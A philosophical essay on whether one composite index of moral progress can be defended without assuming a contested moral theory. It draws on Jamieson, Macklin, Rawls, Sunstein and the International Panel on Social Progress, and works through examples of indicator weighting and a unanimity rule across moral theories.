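# Can a single index of moral progress be defended without presupposing a contested moral theory?

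## What an index of moral progress is and where moral judgement enters it

Moral progress is improvement in the moral condition of a person, a society or humanity as a whole. The usual examples are the abolition of slavery, votes for women and the decline of judicial torture. An index of moral progress is a set of moral values or indicators used to judge whether a society is morally better at one time than at another. A single index combines these into one overall verdict or number.

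Ranking two states of a society morally requires moral standards. Philosophers have proposed general accounts of what is good, right or just, known as normative theories, but each is contested, meaning that some informed people reject it after careful reflection. Can anyone defend a single index without presupposing one of these theories?

Suppose that in 1900 most people in a country live in villages where family, church and employer decide whom they marry and what work they do, and where neighbours nurse the sick and bury the poor. By 2000 people choose their own spouses, jobs and beliefs, but many die alone. Musschenga and Meynen (2017), in *Moral Progress*, an introduction to a set of papers on the subject, give this pattern of more individual freedom and less solidarity as an example of gains and losses that are hard to compare. People may disagree about whether the country has made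 moral progress, and some may deny that the question has an answer. Anyone who applies a single index must reach a verdict and be able to say what it is based on.

### The Naïve Conception

Much of the recent discussion starts from a definition that the philosopher Dale Jamieson gave in *Is There Progress in Morality?* (2002) and restated in *Slavery, Carbon, and Moral Progress* (2017). On this definition, which he named the Naïve Conception, moral progress occurs when a later state of affairs is better than an earlier one, or when right acts become more common. The first half suits philosophers who begin with the value of outcomes, and the second suits those who begin with the rightness of conduct. Musschenga and Meynen keep only the first half as the definition and treat the spread of right acts as a criterion of progress.

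One half of Jamieson's definition can be met without the other. In a famine, neighbours may share more scrupulously than they ever did, so right acts become more common while the state of affairs gets worse. Because Jamieson joins the halves with "or", the definition would count this as progress, but someone building an index would still have to decide whether to count it.

The half of Jamieson's definition about states of affairs also seems too broad. Albersmeier (2022) points out in *The Concept of Moral Progress* that it would count a rainstorm that ends a drought as moral progress. Jamieson does require close causal, cultural and temporal connections between the two states, but Albersmeier notes that the definition itself doesn't include this requirement. A case from Jamieson's own notes is a bigger problem for the definition. In it, everyone who existed before still exists and is equally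 happy, and there is now one additional, slightly happy person. Jamieson denies that adding people in this way is enough for moral progress, yet someone who adds up happiness would rank the later state higher. Either the definition needs a further clause, or it already relies on a disputed view about the value of extra people.

Bina (2024), in *Normative Ethics and Agency in Progress*, objects that the whole formula is too vague because it doesn't specify in what way things must be better or which acts are right. As an objection to the definition, this seems to me too strict, since the openness allows people with different moral outlooks to use the same words.

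Bina asks more of the Naïve Conception than Jamieson meant it to give. But the definition is open enough that a utilitarian and a Kantian can both accept it and still disagree about every case, so it doesn't help decide what an index should contain.

### The descriptive and the normative part

Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, divide any claim of progress into a descriptive element, that a certain change has occurred, and a normative element, that the change was for the better. Homicide rates in Europe, for example, have fallen roughly fiftyfold over five and a half centuries. Historians can check that figure against records, but calling the fall an improvement requires a moral standard. Hardly anyone notices the standard because nobody defends homicide. The normative element is harder to overlook in the country that gained liberty and lost solidarity, since its citizens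 could agree on every statistic and still disagree about whether the change was for the better.

Buchanan and Powell add a condition about what causes an improvement. In 212 the emperor Caracalla extended Roman citizenship to all free adult men in the empire, perhaps only to raise taxes and recruit soldiers. They regard the edict as an improvement from a moral point of view, but reserve moral progress "in the robust sense" for changes that involve people's moral capacities. Lumer (2025), in *Moral progress*, by contrast, counts even the end of the Little Ice Age, arguing that individual well-being is the only thing of intrinsic moral value. The dispute affects which improvements count as moral progress. On either view, someone must first establish that the later state is better, and an index is meant to provide that comparison.

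### Building an index, step by step

Statisticians have long combined many measurements into one. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to ranking countries on such things as competitiveness and sustainable development, sets out ten steps, from developing a theoretical framework to presenting the results. Some are largely technical, such as filling gaps in the data. Five operations matter here, and the imaginary country can illustrate them.

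The builder starts by choosing the values, in this case liberty and solidarity. This is openly a moral judgement, and so is leaving out piety, equality or the treatment of animals.

The builder then chooses indicators, the measurable stand-ins for the values. This choice is partly empirical, since the builder has to check, for example, whether membership of mutual-aid societies tracks solidarity, but it also involves moral judgement. The European Commission, in its *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards*, tells builders to orient every indicator so that a higher score means better performance. A rising divorce rate may show that people are free to leave bad marriages or that family ties are weakening, so the builder has to decide whether to count it as an improvement or a decline.

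The builder then converts the indicators to a common scale. A standard method, min-max, subtracts the lowest value in the range from the observed value, divides by the width of the range and multiplies by 100. The choice of range affects how much a given change counts. If the builder doubles the width of the solidarity range without moving its lowest point, any given loss of solidarity lowers the solidarity score by half as much.

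Weights follow. They "commonly represent the relative importance of each indicator", as the European Commission puts it in *Tools for Composite Indicators Building*, and in a moral index the importance in question is moral. Finally the builder combines the weighted scores. The simplest rule is a weighted sum. With L for the liberty score, S for the solidarity score and w for the weight of liberty, the index is

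I = wL + (1 − w)S.

Let liberty rise from 40 to 90 while solidarity falls from 70 to 30. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic would be the same with real ones:

| Method | 1900 | 2000 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, equal weights | 55 | 60 | better |
| Sum, liberty 0.4 and solidarity 0.6 | 58 | 54 | worse |
| Same unequal weights, solidarity range doubled | 37 | 45 | better |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 52.9 | 52.0 | worse |

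With the original scales and a weighted sum, the country has improved if w is above 4/9 (about 0.44) and declined if w is below it. The geometric mean, here the square root of L times S, penalises a very low score on either value, so it gives a different answer from the sum even at equal weights. Choosing between the two methods involves a moral judgement about how far a gain in one value may make up for a loss in another. If no amount of liberty can make up for lost solidarity, the two values are in one sense incommensurable, and adding them is a mistake whatever the weights.

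Saisana and Tarantola (2002) say that building a composite indicator requires judgement in selecting indicators, choosing a model and setting weights, among other stages, and recommend making these judgements openly and on sound statistical principles. Good statistics would show that this country's ranking depends on giving liberty a weight near 0.44, but whether liberty deserves more is a moral question.

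### A list, a partial ordering and a single number

People who defend "an index" may be defending a list of the values that count, a partial ordering that ranks only some pairs of states, or a single number that ranks every pair.

The list of values alone determines very little. Adding the principle that a state is better if it does better on some value and worse on none gives a partial ordering, but this doesn't rank the country's earlier and later states in the example, because one value rose and the other fell. Rough agreement about weights allows more states to be ranked. If everyone who accepts the list, the scales and the weighted sum gives liberty a weight between 0.5 and 0.8, they can all agree that the country improved, even if they give it different scores. If their weights run from 0.3 to 0.8, they won't all agree, and the two states remain unranked.

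Jamieson notes that claims of moral progress need only a partial ordering. We may know that A is better than B without knowing how C compares with either, and still hold that the change from B to A was progress. This is surely right, and it answers the objection that nobody can speak of progress without ranking all of history. But a partial ordering doesn't justify a single number. A philosopher who shows that liberty and solidarity both matter has defended a list, and would need much more argument to justify an index score of 60.

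### Theories and evaluative bases

Albersmeier observes that any normative theory implies an account of moral progress, in which progress is the wider acceptance and better practice of that theory. The main families of normative theory differ as follows.

Consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes. Classical utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, count only pleasure and pain and give everyone's equal weight. Kantians hold that morality consists of duties that bind rational beings, including the duty never to treat one another merely as means. For Kant, an act has moral worth only if it is done from duty, which would make progress hard to measure because people often do not know even their own motives. Virtue ethicists look first to character. Contractualists look for principles that people could justify to one another, and care ethicists focus on relationships of dependence and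 attention. Perfectionists value human excellence in art, science or culture. Jamieson finds in some passages of Nietzsche a "brutal" perfectionism, on which the misery of the many may have to grow so that a few can create, and more suffering could therefore be a sign of progress.

These theories would yield different indices for the country in the example. A classical utilitarian would count liberty and solidarity only insofar as they affect pleasure and pain. A Kantian would probably give liberty weight of its own, and a care ethicist might regret the loss of solidarity between neighbours.

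One can judge progress with less than a theory, however. Musschenga and Meynen call the moral beliefs, values, principles and rules behind a judgement of progress its "evaluative base". The base can be a normative theory, a single moral tradition or the overlap between several traditions. The tradition that the Dutch share is a sufficient base for persuading them that Dutch conduct and institutions match Dutch moral beliefs better now than a century ago. A European or American audience would require a wider base. Every index that yields moral verdicts therefore needs an evaluative base, but whether that base has to be a theory remains open.

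There is still some reason to use a theory of value, because it can help set the weights in an index. Jamieson, whom Bina quotes, describes such a theory as a structure in which a few "deep" values, together with facts about particular people and societies, imply many "shallow" ones. If well-being is the one deep value, the relative importance of liberty and solidarity depends on how much each contributes to well-being, which research can in principle find out. A tradition that simply honours both liberty and solidarity provides no such way to weight them.

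### Three readings of the question

The phrase "without presupposing a contested moral theory" can set three quite different tests.

On the strict reading, the defence cannot contain any moral premise. Lumer attempts something close to this. He proposes to justify the criteria of moral progress by standards of good reasoning and by prudential value, meaning what is good for each individual. A shared moral standard might qualify, for instance, because it helps to resolve conflicts of interest. He argues that starting from a moral criterion one happens to hold would base everything on an unjustified premise and convince only those who already share it. But the normative part of a progress claim is moral, so his argument still has to end in a moral standard. Many Kantians reject the standard he reaches, which is aggregate well-being with priority for the worse off.

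The shared-premise reading allows moral premises, provided that adherents of every serious theory accept them. *Vindicating Moral Progress?* (2021), a post on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association (APA), gives as examples the wrongness of slavery and the moral equality of all human beings, which consequentialists, Kantians, virtue ethicists, contractualists and care ethicists endorse for different reasons. But deciding which theories are serious can itself require a moral judgement, as it does when someone excludes the brutal perfectionist for being indifferent to suffering. Agreement among theories also differs from agreement among people. The post cites a 2020 Pew survey in which 94 per cent of Swedes and 7 per cent of Nigerians thought that society should accept homosexuality. And people who agree on a list of values may disagree about the weights, since they can agree that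 liberty and solidarity both matter without agreeing that liberty deserves a weight above 0.44.

The argued-premise reading permits contested premises if the defender argues for them rather than merely assuming them. Jamieson defends his own index this way. This test is the easiest of the three to meet, perhaps too easy, because adherents of every theory can offer arguments. Whether an index passes then depends on what counts as a good enough argument. An index that passes may also remain contested, since a critic can follow the whole argument, make no identifiable mistake, and still reject the premise.

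## Jamieson's answer: defend the theories behind the index

Jamieson's index is a list of values. He wrote in 2002 that moral progress, whatever exactly it consists in, plausibly involves at least an end to war and slavery, less poverty and class privilege, more liberty, more power for marginalised groups, and respect for animals and nature. Musschenga and Meynen, who quote the list, regard it as what they call an evaluative base. The list has no weights, and the words "at least" allow for further entries. Jamieson thought that adherents of many moral theories, but not all, would accept it. He saw no way to defend it fully without defending the theories behind it.

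### What is on the list

It matters that the list has several entries, because, as Jamieson remarks in a note, anyone who judged progress by equality alone might conclude that things have got worse since hunter-gatherer times. Greater liberty or the end of slavery could outweigh the loss of equality, but only for someone who already accepts that they count toward progress.

Some entries are much less controversial than others. Hardly anyone now defends slavery, but respect for nature is a newer concern. Jamieson recalls how he came to share part of it. At his school in northern California in the early 1960s, one girl was outraged by air pollution when most of the other pupils had never heard the term. At first they had to strain to see the haze. Then they came to see it as bad, later as a harm, and finally as a moral problem. Jamieson presents this as people learning to see what was there,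 but a sceptic could describe it as one girl's attitude spreading through a school. To answer the sceptic, Jamieson needs a reason to think the pupils' new belief was correct.

The entry on animals and nature also contains a conflict that is easy to miss. In *Morality's Progress*, his 2002 book of essays, Jamieson asks whether it is better to keep a few mountain gorillas in a zoo than to let the species die out. He says most environmentalists think the species must survive no matter what, and he objects that this sacrifices "the lower-case gorilla for the upper case Gorilla". Respect for animals seems to favour the individual gorillas, while respect for nature may favour the species. The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds Jamieson convincing when he argues that virtue ethicists, deontologists and utilitarians can all support respect for animals and nature, but complains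 that he offers no criteria for settling conflicts between the claims of different sentient beings. That complaint is fair against anyone who wants the list to settle such cases, since two people can accept this entry and still disagree about the zoo.

The opening essay of the book, which Jamieson revised for the 2002 article, gives the list along with a more ambitious account of moral progress as "the increasing dominance of objective, impersonal, or agent-neutral reasons for ..." at the expense of personal, agent-relative ones. An agent-neutral reason applies to anybody. If a child is drowning, for example, anyone nearby has a reason to pull her out. An agent-relative reason belongs to a particular person, such as a father's extra reason to save his own daughter. British campaigners against slavery fit this account well because they acted on behalf of distant strangers. But care ethicists,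 who put particular relationships at the centre of morality, would be unlikely to welcome a steady decline of agent-relative reasons.

Jamieson's notes to the article may soften the objection. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Thomas Nagel between balancing the two perspectives, where one might outweigh the other, and harmonising them, where impartial claims become part of how each person sees himself. Even so, a care ethicist could reject the whole account and still accept every entry on the list, so the list is easier to defend than the account.

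### Deep and shallow values

People who disagree about the foundations of morality can accept the same list because its entries may be what Jamieson calls shallow values, which can follow from different deep values.

Different moral theories support the index's entry on slavery. A classical utilitarian starts from the claim that suffering is bad, adds that enslaved people suffer far more than their owners gain, and concludes that ending slavery makes things better. A Kantian starts from the duty never to treat people merely as means, adds that slave owners treat people as property, and reaches the same conclusion. Bina treats agency as the fundamental value and holds that equality and well-being are valuable only when they increase it. He also counts abolition as progress, since slavery takes away people's control over their own lives.

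A value can be deep for one theorist and shallow for another. Liberty may matter to a utilitarian only because free people tend to be happier, while a Kantian may value it for its own sake. The entries on the list therefore don't show which theory their supporter holds, which is much of their appeal to someone who wants to avoid choosing one.

The agreement depends on the facts, more so for some theories than for others. Suppose that in some society enslaved people were content and their labour made everyone else much happier. The utilitarian argument against slavery would then fail because its factual premise would be false, but the Kantian argument would be unaffected. Utilitarians can reply that no such society has existed. This reply seems good enough for an index of actual history, as long as nobody reads the entries as claims about every possible society.

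Jamieson admits that talk of depth may sound foundationalist, as if deep values supported shallow ones but not the reverse. He thinks his picture also suits coherentists, who hold that moral beliefs support one another, and says he could have written "central" and "peripheral" instead. If support runs both ways, a defender of the index can cite confidence that slavery was wrong as a reason to accept the theories that condemn it. A strict foundationalist would have to establish the theory before relying on that confidence.

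### Who would reject the index

Some people believe that moral values simply are religious values, and that moral progress is the spread of Christianity or Buddhism, or greater fidelity to the Koran or the Torah. Jamieson concedes that they would reject his index. They may still agree with him about some cases. Quakers and evangelical Christians, for example, led much of the British campaign against the slave trade. But someone who measures progress only by fidelity to scripture can count abolition as progress only to the extent that scripture condemns slavery. They would also have to rank a free society of unbelievers below an oppressive society of the faithful.

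Absolute deontologists hold that morality consists entirely in obeying rules without exceptions. They have no theory of value, so they don't need a list of values. They can still use the other half of the Naïve Conception and call it moral progress when people break the rules less often. A fall in poverty would count as progress for them only if it reduced rule-breaking, such as theft. Jamieson dismisses the view in a single note as implausible.

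He can't dismiss Kantians along with them, because an index that no Kantian could accept would exclude one of the main families of moral theory. He refers readers to the philosopher Barbara Herman for reminders that Kant is not, in the deepest sense, a deontologist. His claim that many theorists could accept the index depends on a reading of Kant like this one.

Brutal perfectionists, who may welcome more suffering if it leads to great works, could use the same figures as the index but would reverse the sign on some of them. One of Jamieson's notes cites Friedrich Engels's historical claim that without slavery there would have been no Greek state, art or science. A brutal perfectionist who believed this, and who valued Greek art highly enough, would count the growth of slavery in Greece as an improvement.

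Most perfectionists needn't go that far, since one can value excellence and also care about suffering. Jamieson seems to value culture very highly too. He once ranked the loss of Dubrovnik's historic centre as a worse crime than a certain amount of killing and damage suffered by the city's residents, though a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds no argument supporting this remark. A moderate perfectionist might accept his whole list and ask him to add great art and architecture.

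### The argument in steps

Near the end of the article, in a passage that Musschenga and Meynen reprint, Jamieson explains in two sentences what a defence of the index would take. Written out with the premises it seems to need, the argument is:

1. An index of moral progress expresses values.
2. To defend the index fully, one must show that those values deserve their place in it, even against people who reject them.
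3. One can show this only by appealing to normative theories that find a place for the values.
4. So to defend the index fully, one must defend the range of normative theories that find a place for its values.
5. One can defend a normative theory only by appealing to its intrinsic plausibility and by showing that it has fewer and less severe infirmities than its rivals.
6. So to defend the index fully, one must defend that range of theories by their plausibility and by comparing their infirmities with those of their rivals.

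A theory's intrinsic plausibility is how credible it seems on reflection, apart from any premises it might be derived from. An infirmity is a defect, such as an unacceptable verdict, a gap or an inconsistency. The brutal perfectionist's verdict that spreading misery can be progress is an obvious candidate for an infirmity. The absolute deontologist's theory may have a gap, because a theory made up only of rules for conduct gives no reason to call a world without famine better than one with a famine that nobody's wrongdoing caused. Whether comparisons of this kind can justify a theory is a separate dispute.

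Jamieson has few alternatives to this method. He rejects moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, so he can't defend an index by saying that it matches those facts. Realists aren't much better off. They believe that some theory matches the facts, but they still have to find out which one. They would probably do that the same way, by considering how plausible each theory is and what is wrong with it.

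The premise most open to attack is that only normative theories can show that a value belongs in the index. Jamieson writes that he sees "no way" to defend an index fully without defending theories, but that doesn't prove that no other way exists. A successful defense of the values based on agreement between theories, a measurable proxy or the function of morality would provide one.

Jamieson can consistently hold that particular judgements of progress are secure without a theory but that an index covering many values is not. The Blog of the APA lists him among the philosophers who think abolition so obviously progressive that the judgement needs no further argument. This might seem to count against the premise, since if we can know without a theory that abolition was progress, an index may not need one either. But the premise is probably about what it takes to defend an index "fully". A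 person can be certain that slavery was wrong and still be unable to say why respect for nature belongs on the same list, or how to answer someone who would remove it.

### A range of theories

The more charitable reading of Jamieson is that defending a range of theories means showing that those inside the range are better than those outside it. It can't mean showing that each is better than all its rivals, because utilitarianism and Kantianism can't both have the fewest infirmities. On this reading, someone could defend the index without deciding between the two, provided that both are better than the theories of the brutal perfectionist, the absolute deontologist and the person who equates progress with the spread of a religion.

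On this reading the index can be more credible than any of the theories behind it. Suppose that a reader is 30 per cent confident in utilitarianism, 30 per cent in Kantianism and 20 per cent in contractualism, leaving 20 per cent for theories that have no place for Jamieson's values. If at most one of these theories can be correct, and the first three all support the list, she can add their shares:

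0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8.

She can be 80 per cent confident that the values on the list count, even though she thinks each theory supporting them is probably false. The figures are invented, but the reasoning explains why defending a range of theories helps Jamieson.

Her 80 per cent doesn't cover any particular set of weights. A utilitarian and a Kantian could both accept liberty and solidarity but weight them differently. They could then disagree about whether the imaginary country improved. By defending the range, Jamieson can defend the list and some of the rankings that follow from it, but not a single number.

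Another difficulty is that the index determines which theories belong to the range, since they are the theories that find a place for its values. A brutal perfectionist could draw up an index of great works and then point to the range of theories that support it. So having a range of supporting theories doesn't justify an index. Jamieson also has to show that the theories inside the range are better than those outside it, and that comparison may depend heavily on what seems plausible to the person making it. In a footnote, for example, he calls absolute deontology implausible and gives only very brief reasons. He also concedes that the index will be hard to defend against the charge of ethnocentrism.

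Jamieson's defence of the index fails the strict test for not presupposing a contested moral theory, because it relies on moral premises throughout. It would pass the shared-premise test only if the theories that reject his index weren't serious, and he can't assume that, because their defects are part of what he has to show. It passes the argued-premise test if he supplies the arguments his method calls for. He can do that without relying on any single theory, but he must defend the contested claim that the best theory lies within his range.

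### The British slave trade

Jamieson returned to the index fifteen years later in *Slavery, Carbon, and Moral Progress*. He explains how the Naïve Conception fits with various normative and metaethical views, develops the index, and shows how to use it to judge progress. He then turns to the British abolition of the Atlantic slave trade, hoping to find lessons for people who want to end the burning of fossil fuels.

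In 1791 Parliament rejected a bill to abolish the slave trade. Abolitionists responded with the "blood sugar" campaign, which connected the sugar eaten in England with the suffering of enslaved people across the Atlantic. At least 300,000 people boycotted sugar, then Britain's largest import. Parliament outlawed the trade in 1807. Jamieson argues that people will support moral change over a great distance in space, time or scale only if something reconnects the cause and the harm in their minds.

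The case fits the Naïve Conception well. If buying slave-grown sugar was wrong, right acts became more common as soon as the boycott spread, years before Parliament changed the law. The state of affairs also improved after 1807. By the index's values, this was an improvement because ending the trade extended liberty to people whom British ships would otherwise have carried into slavery. It was also a step towards ending slavery, although slavery remained legal in British colonies until the 1830s.

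Most people who compare abolition with climate policy draw a lesson about moral perception, much as Jamieson does. Lawlor and Wood (2025), in *Climate Change and Lessons from the Abolition of Slavery*, accept that lesson but think that others matter more, including the price that governments paid. To end slavery, the British government gave slave owners £20 million, equal to 40 per cent of state spending in 1834. The Treasury says that the country finished paying off the resulting debt only in 2015. Lawlor and Wood's disagreement with the usual lesson is about how abolition came about, not whether it was progress. But the payment also matters for the index, because the public bore the cost and the money went to owners, many of them rich, rather than to the people they had enslaved. On Jamieson's list, emancipation was an enormous gain under slavery and liberty, and the compensation was a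 setback under class privilege.

Hardly anyone thinks that the payment outweighed the freedom it bought, and we don't need precise weights to see this. So even the standard example of moral progress involves some weighing. It is an easy case because utilitarians, Kantians and the other theorists in Jamieson's range would all agree that the freedom mattered more.

The United States is a harder case because, as Lawlor and Wood note, abolition there took a civil war, which freed some four million people without compensation to their owners. Jamieson's list includes both the end of war and the end of slavery, and in the 1860s Americans ended slavery through war. Someone who compared only 1860 with 1870 would find slavery gone and the country at peace in both years, and would miss the war dead. Jamieson seems willing to consider what happens along the way. He doubts that a brief improvement would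 count as moral progress if it were a necessary step towards the world's becoming very bad, very fast. By the same reasoning, a war might be a terrible part of a change that was progress overall. A utilitarian could accept this after weighing the deaths against the freedom gained. A pacifist who thinks that killing in war is always wrong might refuse to weigh them at all, even while agreeing with Jamieson about every value on the list.

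## Building the index on what rival theories share

Jamieson held that fully defending an index requires defending the theories behind it. One way to avoid that work is to build the index only from values that all the main theories endorse, whatever their reasons. According to a post on the Blog of the APA, widely shared moral judgements are a more promising start than trying to convert everyone to one theory, such as utilitarianism. A Kantian and a utilitarian could then use the same index without either persuading the other.

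### Macklin's two principles

The philosopher Ruth Macklin proposed an index of this kind in *Moral Progress* (1977), with just two principles, which Musschenga and Meynen quote in full. Under the principle of humaneness, one culture, society or era ranks above another if it shows "more sensitivity to (less tolerance of) the pain and suffering of human beings". Under the principle of humanity, it ranks higher if it shows more recognition of people's inherent dignity, basic autonomy or intrinsic worth. Macklin looks for evidence in laws, customs, institutions and practices.

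The principle of humaneness comes from utilitarian theory and the principle of humanity from Kantian theory, but each side can accept the other's principle. Kantians recognise a duty to help people in distress, and utilitarians can respect autonomy on the grounds that people who run their own lives tend to be happier.

Even Macklin's principle of humaneness, which has utilitarian origins, isn't quite the one a utilitarian would write. It concerns how a society responds to suffering rather than how much suffering it contains. A city that nurses its sick through a plague could rank above a healthy city where crowds gather to enjoy executions. A classical utilitarian, who counts the pain itself, might rank the two cities the other way round.

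Macklin returned to both principles in *Against Relativism*, a 1999 book on medical ethics across cultures. Laurie and Grodin's (2000) review, also titled *Against Relativism*, opens with female genital cutting, which an estimated 85 to 115 million women had undergone at the time. The practice causes pain and denies a say to girls too young to consent, so a society that gives it up advances on both principles.

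The book also discusses telling dying patients the truth, where the two principles can conflict. Suppose that doctors in one country hide a terminal diagnosis to spare the patient distress, while doctors in another disclose it and let the patient decide what to do. If concealment reduces suffering, the first country does better on humaneness and the second on humanity. As Macklin words them, doing better on either principle is enough for a higher rank, so taken literally they rank each country above the other. The obvious fix is to rank a society higher only if it does better on one principle and no worse on the other, which leaves these two countries unranked relative to each other.

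### Agreement without a common theory

The political philosopher John Rawls described a similar kind of agreement in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He expected citizens of a free society to keep holding different religions and philosophies, but thought they could still reach an "overlapping consensus", in which each finds moral reasons within their own outlook to support the same principles of justice. Rawls contrasted this with a truce. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants who tolerated each other only because neither side could win had no reason to continue once one side grew stronger.

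Cresti (2020) points out in *The definition of «moral progress». Material vs. formal definitions of «morality»* that Rawls's phrase also fits the agreement between utilitarians and Kantians about abolishing slavery. But Rawls wanted a consensus on the basic institutions of a democracy, and an index of moral progress usually covers more. People who agree on a constitution may disagree about private charity or the treatment of animals.

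The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a more modest kind of agreement in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). Judges with different philosophies often agree on a result, and perhaps on a narrow principle that covers it, without agreeing on any deeper theory. Outside the courts, people may want to protect an endangered species because they think species matter in themselves, because it keeps an ecosystem stable, or because it might yield a medicine. They can pass a law to protect it without settling which reason is correct.

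Sunstein also noted the reverse case, in which people writing a constitution may agree on an abstract word such as "equality" but disagree about what it requires in particular cases. This is a problem for an index because its entries are usually abstract. Two people may both want liberty on the list, though one means freedom from state interference and the other means having the education and income to make real choices. The first person could then count a tax that pays for schools as a loss of liberty, while the second could count it as a gain.

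Human rights are more specific, and most governments have accepted them on paper. Musschenga and Meynen note that some philosophers, including Buchanan, regard them as the most fitting basis for judging progress. In 1948 the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by forty-eight votes to none, with eight abstentions. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain told of a UNESCO meeting where someone was astonished that supporters of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. The supporters replied that they agreed about the rights on condition that nobody asked them why.

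An index based on the declaration would record how well law and practice protect each right. It would cover slavery, torture, free speech and schooling, but omit animals and nature, which are on Jamieson's list. Its defender would also need to separate the list of rights from any particular theory of human rights. Musschenga and Meynen class theories of human rights with the normative theories that claim universal validity, and philosophers dispute those theories as much as utilitarianism.

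### The Social Progress panel's list

More than 300 academics, including the economist Amartya Sen, spent four years on the report of the International Panel on Social Progress (2018), according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Rethinking Social Progress in the 21st Century*. *Social progress* (Richardson, Schokkaert and colleagues, 2017), the final draft of the report's second chapter, sets out the standards for judging whether a society has improved.

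They divide these standards into values, which make a state of affairs worth bringing about, and principles, which guide conduct. The values include well-being, freedom, solidarity, esteem, cultural goods, the environment and security. The principles include basic rights, distributive justice, beneficence, the rule of law, democracy and toleration. They include both kinds because a better outcome can be achieved by wrongful means. Lower infant mortality is good, for example, but this doesn't permit anyone to steal money to buy the medicines.

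In *Social Progress... A Compass*, an earlier draft of the chapter, Richardson, Schokkaert and colleagues wrote that they would rather include too many dimensions than leave out an important one. So their list isn't confined to what all theories share. Libertarians hold that justice consists only in respecting people's basic rights. Richardson and colleagues call respect for basic rights the most uncontroversial principle of social justice, but they also list principles of distribution that libertarians reject.

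A long list can still support verdicts that everyone accepts. If a country improves on every entry, it ranks higher on any theory that counts only those entries and treats more of each as better. Richardson and colleagues call this dominance and regard such cases as easy. But each added entry is another way a country might get worse, so dominance becomes rarer as the list grows.

Richardson and colleagues propose a report card for each value or principle, showing how its indicators change over time or differ between countries, instead of combining the entries into one measure. In their view, when some indicators improve and others decline, people need "an intelligent conversation" to reach an overall judgement, and the final verdict on a society should come from informed, democratic deliberation. They allow that a provisional set of weights may help to start the conversation, but they think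 any explicit weighting of things as different as esteem, cultural heritage and freedom will distort the distinctions between them.

Richardson and colleagues also looked for a way to say more without fixing the weights. They assume convexity, meaning that the more a society has of one good thing, the less a further gain in it matters relative to other things. Income per head in the United States almost tripled after 1950 while inequality worsened, so a given gain in equality should now justify giving up more income than it did then. We can infer from this which way the relative weights should have moved, but not where they started, so we can't settle whether the country is better overall than in 1950. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that convexity is itself a normative claim. Someone who gives basic liberties absolute priority over wealth would reject it for that pair of values.

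### The unanimity rule

One can state the appeal to shared verdicts exactly. Let T be the set of theories that the builder of the index admits, and write B ≻ₜ A when theory t ranks state B above state A. Then

B ≻ A if and only if B ≻ₜ A for every t in T.

State B counts as better than state A only if every admitted theory ranks B higher. If each theory ranks states consistently, so does this rule, because when all the theories put C above B and B above A, they all put C above A as well.

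For example, Grand Duke Peter Leopold abolished capital punishment in Tuscany in 1786. Cresti observes that even people who accept capital punishment can welcome the reform, because under the old law the state executed dissidents and political opponents as well as murderers. An imaginary law (B) that allows the execution of murderers only falls between the old law (A) and abolition (C).

An abolitionist theory of punishment ranks C first, then B, then A. A retributive theory, on which murderers deserve to die but killing the innocent is a worse injustice than sparing the guilty, ranks B first, then C, then A. Both theories rank C above A, so Peter Leopold's reform counts as an improvement under the rule. Both also rank B above A. But they rank B and C in opposite orders, so the rule leaves that pair unranked, which is not the same as ranking the two laws equal.

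Now suppose that the builder admits a third theory, on which the ruler's security comes first and the fear of execution protects it. It ranks A over B over C, and all the agreement disappears:

| Pair | Abolitionist | Retributive | Ruler's security | First two theories | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B | B | A | B is better | unranked |
| A and C | C | C | A | C is better | unranked |
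| B and C | C | B | B | unranked | unranked |

Adding a theory can remove rankings from the index but never add any. If five theories ranked states at random, without ties and independently of one another, they would all agree on an average of one pair in sixteen. The strategy depends on the main moral theories agreeing far more often than that, as they do about slavery, torture and famine.

Their agreement is less impressive, though, given how philosophers choose theories. A theory that approved of slavery would lose most of its defenders, so the surviving theories can be expected to condemn it. Work on moral progress often relies on such convictions too. In *What Is Moral Progress?*, a chapter of their book, Buchanan and Powell begin with a list of developments that seem at first to be progress. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah does much the same with the end of duelling and foot-binding.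 Cresti objects that Appiah needs to say why these changes count as progress when the change in morality under the Nazis does not.

The post on the Blog of the APA compares moral agreement to agreement about where a café is, which is good evidence but can be wrong. People's agreement about the café is good evidence partly because each of them found it independently. Theories that philosophers have adjusted to fit the same judgement about slavery are more like people who all looked at the same map. Their agreement shows that the judgement fits many moral outlooks, but it supports the judgement less than the number of theories suggests.

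Ranking states by a majority of theories, instead of requiring unanimity, would stop one eccentric theory from blocking every verdict, but majority rankings can be cyclic. Suppose one theory ranks C over B over A, another B over A over C, and a third A over C over B. Two of the three put C above B, two put B above A, and two put A above C, so no state comes out best. The builder would also have to decide how to count theories. If act and rule utilitarianism count as two theories, utilitarians get two votes. Unanimity avoids both problems but leaves many pairs unranked.

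### Agreed values, disputed weights

People who agree on every entry in a list can still disagree about how much each entry counts. Rawls listed this among the reasons reasonable people differ. Maritain similarly remarked that liberals and communists might draw up identical lists of human rights and still rank them differently when rights conflicted.

The index cannot rank the imaginary country's states before and after it gained liberty and lost solidarity if just one admitted theory gives liberty too little weight for the gain to outweigh the loss. This is true even if the change is an improvement under every other theory.

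The unanimity rule can still settle some trade-offs. An index that required improvement on every entry of Jamieson's list could not rank British emancipation, because slave owners were paid compensation. The unanimity rule counts emancipation as progress if the freedom gained outweighs the compensation under every admitted theory's own weights.

The rule yields a partial ordering, which is enough for claims of progress, as Jamieson noted, but not for a single number. In the Tuscan case, scores of 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C fit everything on which the abolitionist and retributive theories agree, but so do scores of 0, 2 and 1. Choosing either set means taking a side on whether the state may execute murderers, the question that divides the two theories.

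### Which theories to admit

The unanimity rule gives every admitted theory a veto, so the choice of theories largely determines the results. In the Tuscan case, most readers will want to exclude the theory that puts the ruler's security first. The natural reason is that it treats dissidents' lives as expendable, which is a moral objection.

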